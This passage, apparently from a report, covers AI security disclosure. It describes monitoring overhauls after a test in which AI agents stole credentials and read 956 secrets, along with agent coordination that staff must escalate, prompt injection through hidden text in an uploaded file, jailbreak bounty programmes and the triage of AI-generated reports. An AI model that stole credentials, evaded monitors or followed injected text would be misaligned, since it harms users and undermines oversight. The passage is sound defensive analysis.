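After the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic said it had developed better classifiers to flag malicious activity. It went further after the 2026 test incidents, temporarily halting training, tightening security and making organisational changes, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a public incident monitor.

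Hugging Face has changed its alerts so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week. This addresses an obvious weakness, since the break-in began on a Saturday. But it helps only if the software rates the signal as serious, and that step failed in July.

OpenAI announced the largest set of changes. It is setting up the same basic monitoring across its research systems, adding sensors to individual machines, and planting tripwires that no legitimate program should touch. It is also extending automated review of the models' reasoning and aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools.

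OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The company is also building tools that would stop a test automatically if nobody answers.

On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43, agents had stolen the credentials they used to read 956 stored secrets, including some belonging to the monitoring tool. Staff began stopping the test at 17:37. A team that met both new limits would have paused it by about 13:03, before the agents read the secrets.

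The new rule would also have made a difference on 27 June, when staff had a real alert, a correct explanation and no instruction to stop. The rule requires staff to pause unless they can show that the alert is false. OpenAI is also writing down which behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and who may decide to shut something down.

OpenAI says its current system for reviewing reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But the company already knew what to look for when it made the claim, and it has not said how often the system raises false alarms. With so many runs to read, even a low rate could mean several false pages a day. Staff would have to pause legitimate research whenever they couldn't decide within half an hour whether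 an alert was real. After a few months, some of them would probably start assuming again that flagged activity was harmless.

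## How does someone report a flaw in an AI system?

In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face could contact each other directly to compare evidence because both had security teams working on the case. A policyholder who sees a broken picture, or a researcher who finds the hidden sentence that caused it, must first find out where to report it. There are five main channels.

| Channel | Whom it suits | Main drawback |
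|---|---|---|
| Feedback button in the product | A user who wants to flag a bad answer in a few seconds | Little room to explain how the problem arises, and usually no reply |
| Security address or web form | Anyone who has found a vulnerability, including a customer's staff | The sender may not know what the company accepts |
| Published disclosure policy | A researcher who wants to know beforehand what they may test and publish | Usually no payment |
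| Bounty programme | A researcher who wants payment for the work | Pays only for listed kinds of flaw, and may require secrecy |
| Neutral coordinator | Someone whose finding affects several companies, or whose report got no answer | Cannot force a company to fix anything |

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe trying Google's feedback buttons. They could mark a reply as unsafe, but they had nowhere to describe the method that produced the reply, and they got no acknowledgement. A button is good enough for reporting the policyholder's broken picture, provided somebody reads the complaints.

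The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit* explains that a dedicated email address or web form gets a report to the people who can help fix the problem. Many companies also publish the address in security.txt, a small file stored in the same place on every website that has one. Anthropic's file links to its reporting form and policy, and gives an expiry date at the end of 2026 so that researchers can tell whether the details are still current.

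The best-known neutral coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. Since 1988 it has received reports, contacted the affected companies, negotiated a period of secrecy while they work on fixes, and published advisories afterwards. A researcher who found the garage's trick in one insurer's assistant would not need CERT/CC, but probably would if the trick worked in forty companies' assistants.

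### What 264 AI vendors accept

Many AI companies have no public channel for reporting flaws. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security Symposium, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied 264 vendors from product lists compiled by the market research firm Gartner. They searched security.txt files, bounty platforms and the vendors' websites, and found no channel for 96 vendors (36%). Another 40% paid for reports, 16% had a disclosure policy without payment, and 8% gave only a contact address.

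Piao and colleagues found that only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities. Model providers did best, with 48% mentioning them and only 8% lacking a reporting channel. The researchers also counted which kinds of AI flaw the policies accept and exclude.

| Kind of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying the model | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
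| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

These counts are small because most policies don't mention AI, but they suggest how to word a report. Vendors nearly always accept a flaw described by the security rule it breaks, such as one customer reading another's data, but are less consistent about flaws named after a technique. Someone reporting the garage's attack should therefore start with the stolen bank details and then explain the prompt injection.

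The exclusions cover many of the problems that become public. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to these vendors in the AI Incident Database, but only 5% of vendors accept reports about such problems. The database relies on news coverage and public submissions, so it probably overrepresents these problems relative to security failures that get less publicity.

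A company's policy also doesn't always show what it will fix. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has patched a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run their own code, even though its policy doesn't mention AI vulnerabilities. Piao and colleagues classed 115 vendors as "silent" on such vulnerabilities. A researcher has to send these vendors a report to find out whether they will act on it.

### Response times and legal protection

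Policies that mention AI are also more likely to commit to a timetable for responding. Piao and colleagues found that 65% of them do, compared with 31% of other policies. The commitments range from a fixed limit of 90 days to a reply "as soon as possible", which sets no deadline.

The gap in legal protection is larger. A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against people who test its systems in good faith and follow its rules. It matters because probing a system without permission can break computer misuse laws as well as the terms of service. Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour clause in 67% of the policies that mention AI and 18% of the others.

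The safe harbour clause may not protect someone who tests a model's safeguards. To show that a jailbreak works, a researcher has to make the model produce forbidden answers, which breaks the developer's usage policy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that if the developer's security programme excludes jailbreaks, its safe harbour may not clearly cover jailbreak research. HackerOne, which hosts bounty programmes, lists general safe harbour and AI safe harbour separately. In its entry for Anthropic's former disclosure programme, since merged into Anthropic's public bounty, the general safe harbour is active and the AI field is empty.

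A company also cannot waive other parties' rights. OpenAI tells researchers who test connections between its agents and outside tools to follow the third parties' terms. In the insurer's case, the laboratory's permission would not allow a researcher to upload poisoned estimates to the software firm's live product.

### How four developers' programmes compare

| Programme | What it accepts | Payment and conditions |
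|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, ways around account restrictions | Pays for eligible reports; excludes jailbreaks |
| OpenAI, Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks that defeat its biosafety challenge | $50,000; approved applicants only, under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) |
| Anthropic, Bug Bounty | Security vulnerabilities in its systems | Reports go through HackerOne |
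| Anthropic, Model Safety Bug Bounty | Jailbreaks of its Constitutional Classifiers | Sliding scale; approved applicants only, under an NDA |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreak programme | Jailbreaks that get hacking help from Claude Fable 5 | No payment and no NDA |
| Google, AI Vulnerability Reward Program | Security and abuse flaws in its AI products | Up to $20,000; excludes jailbreaks |

A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden questions. It is far more valuable to an attacker than a trick that gets a single bad answer, so the two laboratories pay for it separately.

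OpenAI (2026) launched its Safety Bug Bounty in March for problems that cause real harm but aren't conventional security vulnerabilities. Before that, according to Piao and colleagues, OpenAI directed reports about model behaviour to a channel that paid nothing. The programme accepts reports of attacks in which someone else's text hijacks a user's agent, but only those that work at least half the time.

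This threshold spares OpenAI's staff a lot of fruitless testing but excludes attacks that could do serious damage. The garage's hidden sentence, for example, succeeds only one time in twenty, which is well below the threshold. A researcher with such a finding could try the programme's case-by-case route, which covers flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include reward amounts or a deadline for replying.

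OpenAI's biological programme is stricter about who may take part. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign an NDA. In July, OpenAI made the programme permanent and doubled the top reward from $25,000 to $50,000. Anthropic's equivalent also requires an application. According to its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, Anthropic sets each reward at its discretion, using an internal scoring guide.

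Google has one programme for both security and abuse problems in its AI products. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that researchers had already earned more than $430,000 for AI-related flaws when the programme opened in October 2025. Google expects reasonable notice before researchers publish and pays only those who give it time to fix the problem, but it doesn't otherwise control what they publish. Its slogan is "we buy bugs, not silence", according to Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*.

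Google's AI programme is separate from its open-source bounty. In October, Markovic (2026) reported in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that the open-source bounty had stopped taking reports of product vulnerabilities after a flood of invalid AI-generated submissions.

Microsoft publishes a separate severity table for AI flaws, which helps a researcher estimate in advance how seriously the company will take a finding. Piao and colleagues found that Microsoft had changed its AI rules more often than any other vendor, mostly to adjust its criteria and rewards. Microsoft's definitions are more precise than most. For example, it describes one kind of attack as an input that makes a model give a "deterministic, but highly unexpected output", which doesn't fit a flaw that appears only some of the time.

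### Do jailbreaks belong in a security programme?

Google gave three reasons for excluding jailbreaks from its reward programme. A jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person who typed it, so its impact on other users is hard to judge. Two jailbreaks may be versions of the same trick, which makes it hard to decide who found it first and should get the reward. Any model may also have infinitely many jailbreaks, so fixing them all may be impossible.

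OpenAI has argued that problems with a model's behaviour are not standalone vulnerabilities that it can fix directly. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* makes a related distinction between security vulnerabilities, which need a fix, and abuse risks, which are often part of how a useful feature works. For instance, a model that explains chemistry well will also help some people who intend harm.

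Google's first reason is sound for a jailbreak that makes a chatbot swear. It is much weaker for one that produces instructions for a weapon, because the people at risk are not in the session. The second reason is a problem for any bounty that pays only the first finder, but a company could still accept jailbreak reports without paying for them.

The third reason is the most serious. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that defenders can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. A report can therefore be useful even if the model remains breakable, just as software companies still want to hear about bugs although they have never fixed them all. This doesn't refute Google's point, since new classes of jailbreaks will keep appearing.

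Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain mainly that researchers have nowhere safe to send a dangerous finding. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, using the address the company gives for problems with its models. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply, so he had no way of knowing whether anyone had acted on his report.

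Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* also gives an email address for jailbreaks, separate from its security form. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that researchers outside the bounty programmes have no safe way to report a jailbreak involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons directly to a developer. The disagreement seems to be over what counts as a reporting channel. An email address is easy to set up, but a researcher also wants to know that an expert will read the message and that the developer will act on it.

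Critics of the bounty programmes object to their secrecy. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to disclose jailbreaks without its consent, even after it has fixed them, and OpenAI's NDA covers all prompts, outputs and findings. Some secrecy is justified because a working jailbreak published too early could help someone make a weapon. But the same jailbreak often works on several companies' models, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say these terms don't clearly allow a researcher to warn the other companies. *Policy Pulse*, a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, similarly described universal jailbreaks in May as "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs" (*Policy Pulse*, 2026).

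Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose limiting the NDAs to harmful outputs and full prompts. Researchers could then describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed delay, and could tell governments and other affected developers immediately. Developers would also publish their severity criteria, and an independent body would eventually receive, grade and forward reports. Both look for jailbreaks professionally, and Gleave runs an organisation that tests models for developers. They would therefore benefit from more open programmes, but anyone can check the terms they quote.

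The UK government's specialists take a position between the two sides. In September 2025 the NCSC and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *From bugs to bypasses*, an AISI post that examines how far ordinary vulnerability disclosure can be adapted to AI safeguards. According to Professional Security, the post proposes two kinds of programme, one that pays for bypasses and one that only accepts reports. It draws partly on AISI's experience helping to judge a public contest in attacking AI agents.

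Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists the main recommendations. A developer should clearly define what counts as success, and review its safeguards and deal with any weaknesses before inviting the public. It should also make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving each one a unique number and letting researchers copy and share the relevant conversation. The agencies warn that sorting the reports could take a lot of work, and that a programme does not in itself make a model safer. They leave open how to judge the severity of a bypass when nobody knows where the model will be used.

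Anthropic is now developing a shared severity scale for hacking with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, which it describes in *Redeploying Fable 5*. It also opened the cyber jailbreak programme in the table. Anyone can report a finding without an NDA, publish it at a time agreed with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome this but think it happened because the US government had reportedly cut off access to Fable 5 over a cyber jailbreak. The programme shows that a developer can accept jailbreak reports without paying reporters or silencing them. Anthropic has not yet offered the same terms for findings about biological or chemical weapons, where an early leak could do more damage.

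### FLARE-AI and reports that concern several companies

Researchers have been proposing broader reporting systems for AI for several years. In 2024, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee argued for "coordinated flaw disclosure", which would extend the practices of software security to safety problems such as biased or harmful output. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) write in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that they and their colleagues also called for legal protection for good-faith testers and tried out their ideas with hundreds of participants at DEF CON, a hacking conference.

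The latest result of this work is a reporting tool, presented in *FLARE-AI* at the machine learning conference ICML (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first compared 12 existing reporting systems run by developers, security agencies and incident databases. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025.

The 12 reporting systems differed in almost every respect. OpenAI's security form had 7 fields and MITRE ATLAS's had 53. Only three systems let people report anonymously (Anthropic's, CERT/CC's and the AI Incident Database's). Only two forms asked whether the reporter had published the flaw or was about to, although the people who handle reports said they needed to know this to decide which reports were urgent. Most forms asked only for the model's name, but developers said they also needed its version, how the reporter had accessed it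 and in which country.

Researchers who found a flaw that affected several developers had to fill in a different form for each one. According to Zhu and colleagues, notifying a dozen organisations could take a day or more. People reporting flaws wanted shorter forms, but those receiving the reports wanted more detail, so Longpre and colleagues had to compromise.

In FLARE-AI, a reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the tool directs the reporter to the proper authorities and does not accept the material, because possessing or sending it can be a crime. The other two answers determine which questions appear next, so someone reporting biased output, for example, doesn't have to describe an attacker.

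FLARE-AI has only six compulsory fields, but reporters can fill in up to 30 to give more detail. It then produces a file in JSON-LD, a format that labels each piece of information so that other programs can read and sort it. Based on the product named in the report, FLARE-AI suggests which developers, coordinators and databases should receive it, and the reporter chooses among them. The reporter can also download the file and send it privately. FLARE-AI does not store reports by default, so someone who broke into it would not find a collection of unfixed flaws.

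For the garage's attack, the researcher would answer yes, yes and no, name the model and the assistant, and attach the estimate. The suggested recipients might include the laboratory and CERT/CC, but probably not a small, little-known software firm, so the researcher would still have to find that firm's address and send it the file.

When FLARE-AI launched on 1 July 2026, it delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For other organisations, it produced the report file and a list of suitable recipients. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still described it as early-stage and noted that it depends on laboratories choosing to take part.

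There is also no evidence yet that the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes. Security researchers tested early versions by filing flaws they had found before, and their comments led to clearer wording and an "unknown" option, but these tests couldn't show what recipients would do with the reports. Six answers may be too few for some recipients. CERT/CC's own form has 13 compulsory fields, so short reports will probably lead to follow-up questions.

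### How an acquirer passes a report on

The insurer has a simpler choice than an independent researcher because it has a contract with the software firm. Its difficulty is getting a complaint from the call centre to someone who can recognise it as a security problem. The following steps would work for the broken picture.

1. **Give staff one internal contact.** The insurer names a person, a deputy and a shared mailbox. Call-centre staff forward anything odd in the assistant's replies, such as unfamiliar links or actions nobody asked for, without having to decide whether it is an attack.
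2. **Save the evidence.** The contact keeps the policyholder's original estimate, the full reply including the address behind the picture, and the date, time and account. A screenshot would lose both the white text and the link. The contact also asks the software firm to stop any automatic deletion of the matching logs.
3. **Remove confidential data from a copy.** The insurer replaces names and account numbers with invented ones in the same format, and leaves the hidden sentence and the layout alone. If it can do so safely in a test account, it checks that the altered file still causes the problem. The original stays inside the company under restricted access.
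4. **Report to the system producer.** The message says what happened, what should have happened, how often the insurer has seen it and whether anyone else knows. It goes to the firm's security contact and says that customer data may be leaking, because a general support desk might treat it as a display fault.
5. **Involve the model producer if necessary.** The software firm tests whether the model follows the hidden sentence outside its own product. If it does, the firm sends the laboratory the altered file, the model version and the response identifiers, then tells the insurer that it has done so.

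If the software firm doesn't answer, the insurer can write to the laboratory directly or contact CERT/CC. It should also switch off image loading or the whole assistant if it can, since customers may keep losing data while the companies discuss whose flaw it is.

*Software Security Code of Practice* (2025), the UK's voluntary code for companies that sell software to businesses, warns that poor communication between organisations and their suppliers can make incidents worse. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies building on someone else's model either forward relevant reports to the model's provider or disclose which AI services they use and direct researchers to the right policy. A buyer can write these recommendations into its contracts.

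| Contract term | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| A report can concern the model's behaviour, including behaviour that appears only some of the time | The firm rejects the report because its code has no bug |
| Each party names a security contact and a deputy | The report waits in a general inbox or during someone's holiday |
| The firm acknowledges a report within one working day and gives a first assessment within five | The insurer can't tell whether anyone is investigating |
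| The firm forwards relevant reports to the model producer and passes back the answer | The laboratory never hears of the flaw |
| The firm preserves relevant logs on request and gives the insurer access to them | The evidence disappears after thirty days |
| The insurer and its hired testers may reproduce a flaw under agreed limits | A test breaks the terms of service |
| Confidentiality clauses allow reports to the model producer, regulators, a coordinator and affected customers | An NDA stops the insurer from warning people |
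| The firm tells the insurer about serious flaws that others report in the same product | The insurer learns of a flaw only when its own customers lose money |

The time limits are examples, and a hospital might want shorter ones. The testing clause needs particular care because the software firm can't give permission on the laboratory's behalf. The firm has to check its contract with the laboratory first, or get the laboratory's consent to offer a test copy of the assistant.

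A regional insurer may have too little bargaining power to get all of these terms, especially from a large supplier with a standard contract. The most useful to insist on are probably the named contact, the preservation of logs and the right to tell the model producer. They put little burden on the supplier, and without them the insurer could have good evidence of an attack but nobody to send it to.

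## How does a team tell a credible report from a worthless one?

When the software firm receives the insurer's message about the broken picture, someone has to decide whether to spend an afternoon on it. Many reports are mistaken and some are invented, so a team needs a quick way to rule out the bad ones before it starts testing. The checks below are ordered roughly from quickest to slowest.

| Check | What the reporter should supply | Ask again when | Close when |
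|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Product, version, steps, what happened and what should have happened | The report is specific but lacks a detail | The reporter doesn't answer the question within a stated time |
| In scope | Which product the flaw affects and who runs it | The flaw may lie in another company's part | The published rules exclude it and nobody is at risk |
| Not a duplicate | The suspected cause as well as the symptom | It resembles an earlier report but arises in a different way | The same fix would cure both |
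| Technically possible | Names of the functions, files or tools involved | One detail is wrong and the rest makes sense | The report depends on something that doesn't exist |
| Reproducible | A script or file, with the number of attempts and successes | The team's results differ from the reporter's | Enough attempts under the same conditions have all failed |
| Security consequence | What an attacker gains and who suffers | The harm may depend on a setting the team hasn't considered | The behaviour is a harmless bug, or the documentation already warns of it |

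An analyst can do the first four checks by reading, usually in minutes. Reproducing a flaw and working out its consequences take much longer. In an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Daniel Stenberg (2026) put this work at "hours to days per issue". Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, an open-source program that transfers data over the internet and has about thirty billion installations. He publishes unusually detailed figures on the reports his project receives.

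The order of the checks also suggests a definition of "credible", which NIST's task RV.1.1 leaves undefined. A report can count as credible if it passes the first four checks, and trying to reproduce the flaw is then part of the investigation. A failed attempt gives the analyst some information but doesn't show that the report was worthless.

The team should handle reports of harm in progress before other reports. The insurer's first message might not include steps to reproduce the problem, but in it the insurer warns that customers' bank details may be leaking. The firm should ask for the uploaded estimate and search its own logs while it waits for a reply.

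### What an analyst can learn by reading

In a guide for people who report flaws, Stenberg asks for a short, human-written opening paragraph that explains the problem and the harm it does. He regards it as a test of whether the reporter understands the flaw. A language model can write such a paragraph too, so a follow-up question is a better test. According to Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports*, some reporters paste Stenberg's questions into an AI tool and send him its long answers. The analyst should look at whether the answer deals with the question, because style alone is weak evidence against a report when an honest reporter may use the same tool to write in English.

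Invented details are often easy to catch. Stenberg's talk debunks a report that blamed a function that did not exist in curl and included a made-up debugger session and memory contents from a crash that never happened. Someone who knows the code can search for the function's name in seconds. The software firm could similarly check reports against its assistant's list of tools. If a reporter claims that the assistant deleted a customer's record, but the assistant has no tool for deleting records, either the claim is wrong or something else deleted the record.

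A model's own statements also need checking. A model asked to reveal its system prompt may make one up, and the reporter may believe it is real. The firm should compare the text with the actual prompt before treating the report as evidence of a leak.

Duplicate reports have become much more common because people run the same AI tools on the same code. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, called its security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" for this reason, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*. But five independent reports of the same flaw suggest that an attacker could find it easily. A team that merges duplicates should keep count of them, because a high count is a reason to fix the flaw sooner.

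Scope rules can save a lot of reading, but Katie Moussouris, who pioneered bug bounties at Microsoft, told Computer Weekly that no attacker has ever followed them. Before closing an out-of-scope report, an analyst should at least check whether it describes harm to someone.

The security consequence is often the hardest part of a report to judge, even when everyone agrees that the bug is real. One reporter showed that curl accepted certain certificates it should have rejected when a web address began with a dot. Curl's team fixed the bug in December 2025. The team declined to create a CVE record, which is an entry in the international catalogue of publicly known vulnerabilities. Such addresses don't work in the internet's naming system, and an attack would need several unlikely conditions. The reporter appealed to MITRE, which helps to run the catalogue. MITRE agreed with the team in June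 2026, more than four months after the dispute began.

### Reproducing a flaw that appears only sometimes

If a flaw appears with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that *n* independent attempts all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For at least a 95% chance of seeing the flaw at least once, an analyst needs ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*) attempts, rounded up. The garage's hidden sentence works one time in twenty, so its *p* is 0.05.

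| How often the flaw works | Chance that 20 attempts all fail | Attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 1 in a million | 5 |
| 20% | 1.2% | 14 |
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |

OpenAI requires that a reported attack work at least half the time. This rule is appealing because, as the table shows, five attempts are usually enough to see such an attack succeed.

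An analyst can use the same formula to work out how much a run of failures rules out. If 100 attempts all fail, the success rate is probably below about 3%, because at any higher rate, 100 straight failures would happen less than 5% of the time. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation of this limit. The analyst should therefore write "no success in 100 attempts, so the rate is probably below 3%" rather than "not reproducible".

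The arithmetic works only if the attempts are independent and match the conditions of the report. Each attempt should start a new conversation and use the product's settings. At temperature zero, a model gives nearly the same reply every time, so 59 attempts may reveal little more than one. The analyst should also run the estimate the same number of times without the hidden sentence, in case the assistant sometimes adds image links anyway.

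A script can make 59 attempts on a chat assistant in a few minutes. An agent that needs ten minutes for each task would take almost ten hours, unless the firm runs several copies at once. Someone also has to define success beforehand. A program can easily check whether a reply contains a link to the garage's domain, but a person may have to read every transcript to judge whether the replies are harmful.

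Suppose an attack worked in 6 of the reporter's 20 attempts and in none of the firm's 20. If both were testing the same thing, the chance that all six successes would fall on the reporter's side is about 1%. The reporter may have invented the result, but it is at least as likely that something differed, such as the model version or the system prompt, so the firm should ask the reporter again about the setup. If the reporter had claimed only 1 success in 20, the firm's 20 failures would not be surprising, and it should run more attempts.

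The number of attempts matters because a single transcript could be the best of three or the best of three thousand. Even an honest "one in three" says little if the reporter tried only three times, since the true rate could be anywhere between about 1% and 91%. With ten successes in thirty attempts, the range narrows to between 17% and 53%. A report about a model's behaviour should therefore state:

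- **The model version**, as the service returned it, and the date, because a hosted model can change overnight.
- **The settings**, including the temperature, the system prompt if the reporter controls it, and the connected tools.
- **The access route**, such as the developer's own app, its API or a reseller, since each may add different instructions and filters.
- **The full transcript**, with any uploaded file and the response identifiers.
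- **The number of attempts and successes**, including the failed attempts, and the rule for counting a success.

The response identifiers also protect against fraud, because anyone can type a fake transcript. If the model producer still holds the conversation, it can look up the identifier and read what the model actually wrote. It may have only thirty days to do this, and under zero data retention it usually can't.

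### What machine-written reports did to curl

Curl paid for vulnerability reports from 2019 until January 2026. Stenberg's *curl bug-bounty stats* (2024) counts 477 reports up to October 2024. About 15% described vulnerabilities, 19% other bugs and 65% neither.

By July 2025, the share of reports that identified genuine vulnerabilities had fallen sharply, to about 5% for the year so far. About 20% of the year's reports were what maintainers call AI slop, text that a language model had plainly made up (Stenberg, 2025, *Death by a thousand slops*). Twelve reports arrived through HackerOne in one week that December, and Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 20 December 2025 that the team had confirmed none of them. The following January, he announced the end of the bounty, which had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and over $100,000 in rewards.

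He also moved reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, but moved it back on 1 March without restoring the rewards. GitHub's reporting system had no labels for slop and no way to publish invalid reports. The reports were changing by then, and in April Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem and that the share of reports confirmed had returned to 15–16%.

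| Period | Reports to curl | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Up to October 2024 | About 6 a month | 15% |
| First half of 2025 | About 2 a week | About 5% |
| April 2026 | One every 20 hours | 15–16% |

The interval for April comes from Stenberg's weekly email of 18 April 2026. The first and last rows have the same confirmed share, but the workload is much larger in the last. At six reports a month, the team had about one vulnerability to fix and five other reports to handle. At one report every twenty hours, it had five or six vulnerabilities and about thirty other reports a month. Stenberg (2026) said in *The pressure* in May that he was spending almost all his days on reports.

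Stenberg wrote in November that about 43% of the year's ordinary reports had described a real bug that was not a vulnerability, more than twice the earlier share. He had said in his October talk that AI is "great at finding bugs" but "still weak at understanding security context".

Two scans of curl support that view. In May, Anthropic's Mythos model reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and after several hours of work the curl team accepted one. Of the other four, three were behaviour that curl's documentation already described and one was an ordinary bug. In November, Anthropic's scanning service reported 45 vulnerabilities in a single email. The team accepted five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found that three were not bugs. The remaining finding had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

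The share in November was low partly because curl has raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability. Even so, anyone who accepted the scanner's labels without checking them would have issued nine times as many security notices as curl did.

### Was it the money or the tools?

Stenberg credits the better reports to a change in tooling, not to the end of the bounty. Asked on social media what had changed, he replied as bagder, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". In fact, curl had just stopped paying for reports and had switched platforms twice. But in a poll he called unscientific, maintainers of more than twenty other projects told him they saw the same trend, and it is unlikely that they had all changed their rules in the same month.

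Removing the rewards may have reduced the number of reports for a while. Stenberg said the flow had "dried out substantially" by the end of February, though he suspected the move to GitHub also contributed. Reports then returned in greater numbers than before, even though there were still no rewards.

Curl was also unusual during the slop period, for reasons nobody has explained. HackerOne's figures showed reports to curl rising sharply over four quarters, while reports to Ruby, Node and Rails, three other open-source projects that paid bounties, stayed flat or fell slightly.

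The curl team stopped taking vulnerability reports for all of July 2026, though customers with paid support contracts kept their usual service. Stenberg (2026) called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He ignored the one report that reached his private address. In his weekly email of 14 August 2026, he wrote that reports were still arriving slowly and that the team had banned the sender of one that was slop.

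The pause went well partly by luck. On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a flaw that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. The report included a complete, runnable demonstration, and the team confirmed the flaw within hours. If she had found it on 1 July, she could not have used curl's reporting form until 3 August. An attacker who found a flaw in July could have exploited it while the form was closed, and nobody knows whether this happened.

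Since 26 October, curl has required people to report minor flaws in public, where anyone can help to assess them. Over 90% of recent reports have been about such flaws. Attackers can read these reports too, which gives them slightly longer to exploit a flaw before the fix comes out. Stenberg accepts this because the flaws are minor and the team could no longer cope.

### New rules at GitHub, Apple and Google

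GitHub also runs a bounty for flaws in its own products. In May 2026 it began requiring a working proof of concept, a demonstration of how an attacker could exploit the flaw and what harm would follow. It also requires researchers to verify anything an AI tool finds before they send it. If a report falls under a published exclusion, GitHub closes it, and the sender's reputation score on HackerOne may fall. GitHub promised that researchers who already did good work would get faster replies as the number of worthless reports decreased.

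In July, GitHub (2026) announced more changes because its queue was still growing. The proof requirement had evidently not solved the problem, though part of the growth came from established researchers working faster.

Since June, Apple has capped the number of reports submitted through its security portal and imposed a 30-day cooling-off period, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*. Researchers can ask for a higher quota.

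The cap soon stopped a report of a real flaw. Bynario, a seven-person security firm in Milan, said ChatGPT had helped it identify more than 50 possible flaws in macOS in three weeks. The firm had reached its limit and couldn't report one in Screen Sharing, which lets someone control a Mac from another computer. According to the firm's account in eSecurity Planet's *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings*, an attacker could read protected data or create files with the highest level of access if the owner had turned on an old kind of password login.

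Apple later contacted Bynario and investigated the flaw. The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported* reports that Bynario's chief executive estimated it would fetch $100,000 to $200,000 on the black market. He has an interest in a high figure, but even if the flaw is worth less, a researcher with a valuable finding and no official way to report it could sell it elsewhere. The *Financial Times* also covered Bynario's story, and most researchers don't get that kind of attention.

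Google went furthest with its freeze on product reports, which took effect on 1 October and covers open-source projects such as the Go programming language. Google said the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid but did not publish a percentage. It still handles earlier reports and, as Markovic notes, may accept some that affect its cloud products through a separate programme. It has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. Until then, it also directs researchers to a programme that pays people to improve the security of its code, such as by fixing a problem themselves.

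### What each remedy removes and what it may lose

| Remedy | Noise it removes | Genuine reports it may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Required proof of concept | Claims with no evidence, and crashes that never happened | Harm that a user saw but can't reproduce; attacks that rarely work |
| Reputation scores | Repeated bad reports from the same account | Good reports from newcomers |
| Caps on reports | Bulk submissions from one sender | Findings from the most productive researchers |
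| No rewards | Guesses by people hoping for easy money | Work by researchers who live on bounties |
| Automated triage | Duplicates and reports on excluded subjects | Unusual flaws that don't resemble earlier ones |
| Temporary closure | Everything sent during the pause | Urgent flaws, which wait until intake reopens |

None of the organisations has published how many genuine reports it lost, so the last column rests on reasoning and a few cases.

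A team needs a demonstration of a bug to test its fix, and requiring one with each report gives that work to the person who can best do it. But AI tools can now write demonstrations too. All 45 findings in Anthropic's November email came with one, and 40 were still not vulnerabilities. A proof requirement filters out invented bugs well, but it often lets through real bugs that harm nobody. A team should also exempt customers who report signs of an attack, because the policyholder with the broken picture could never have supplied a proof of concept.

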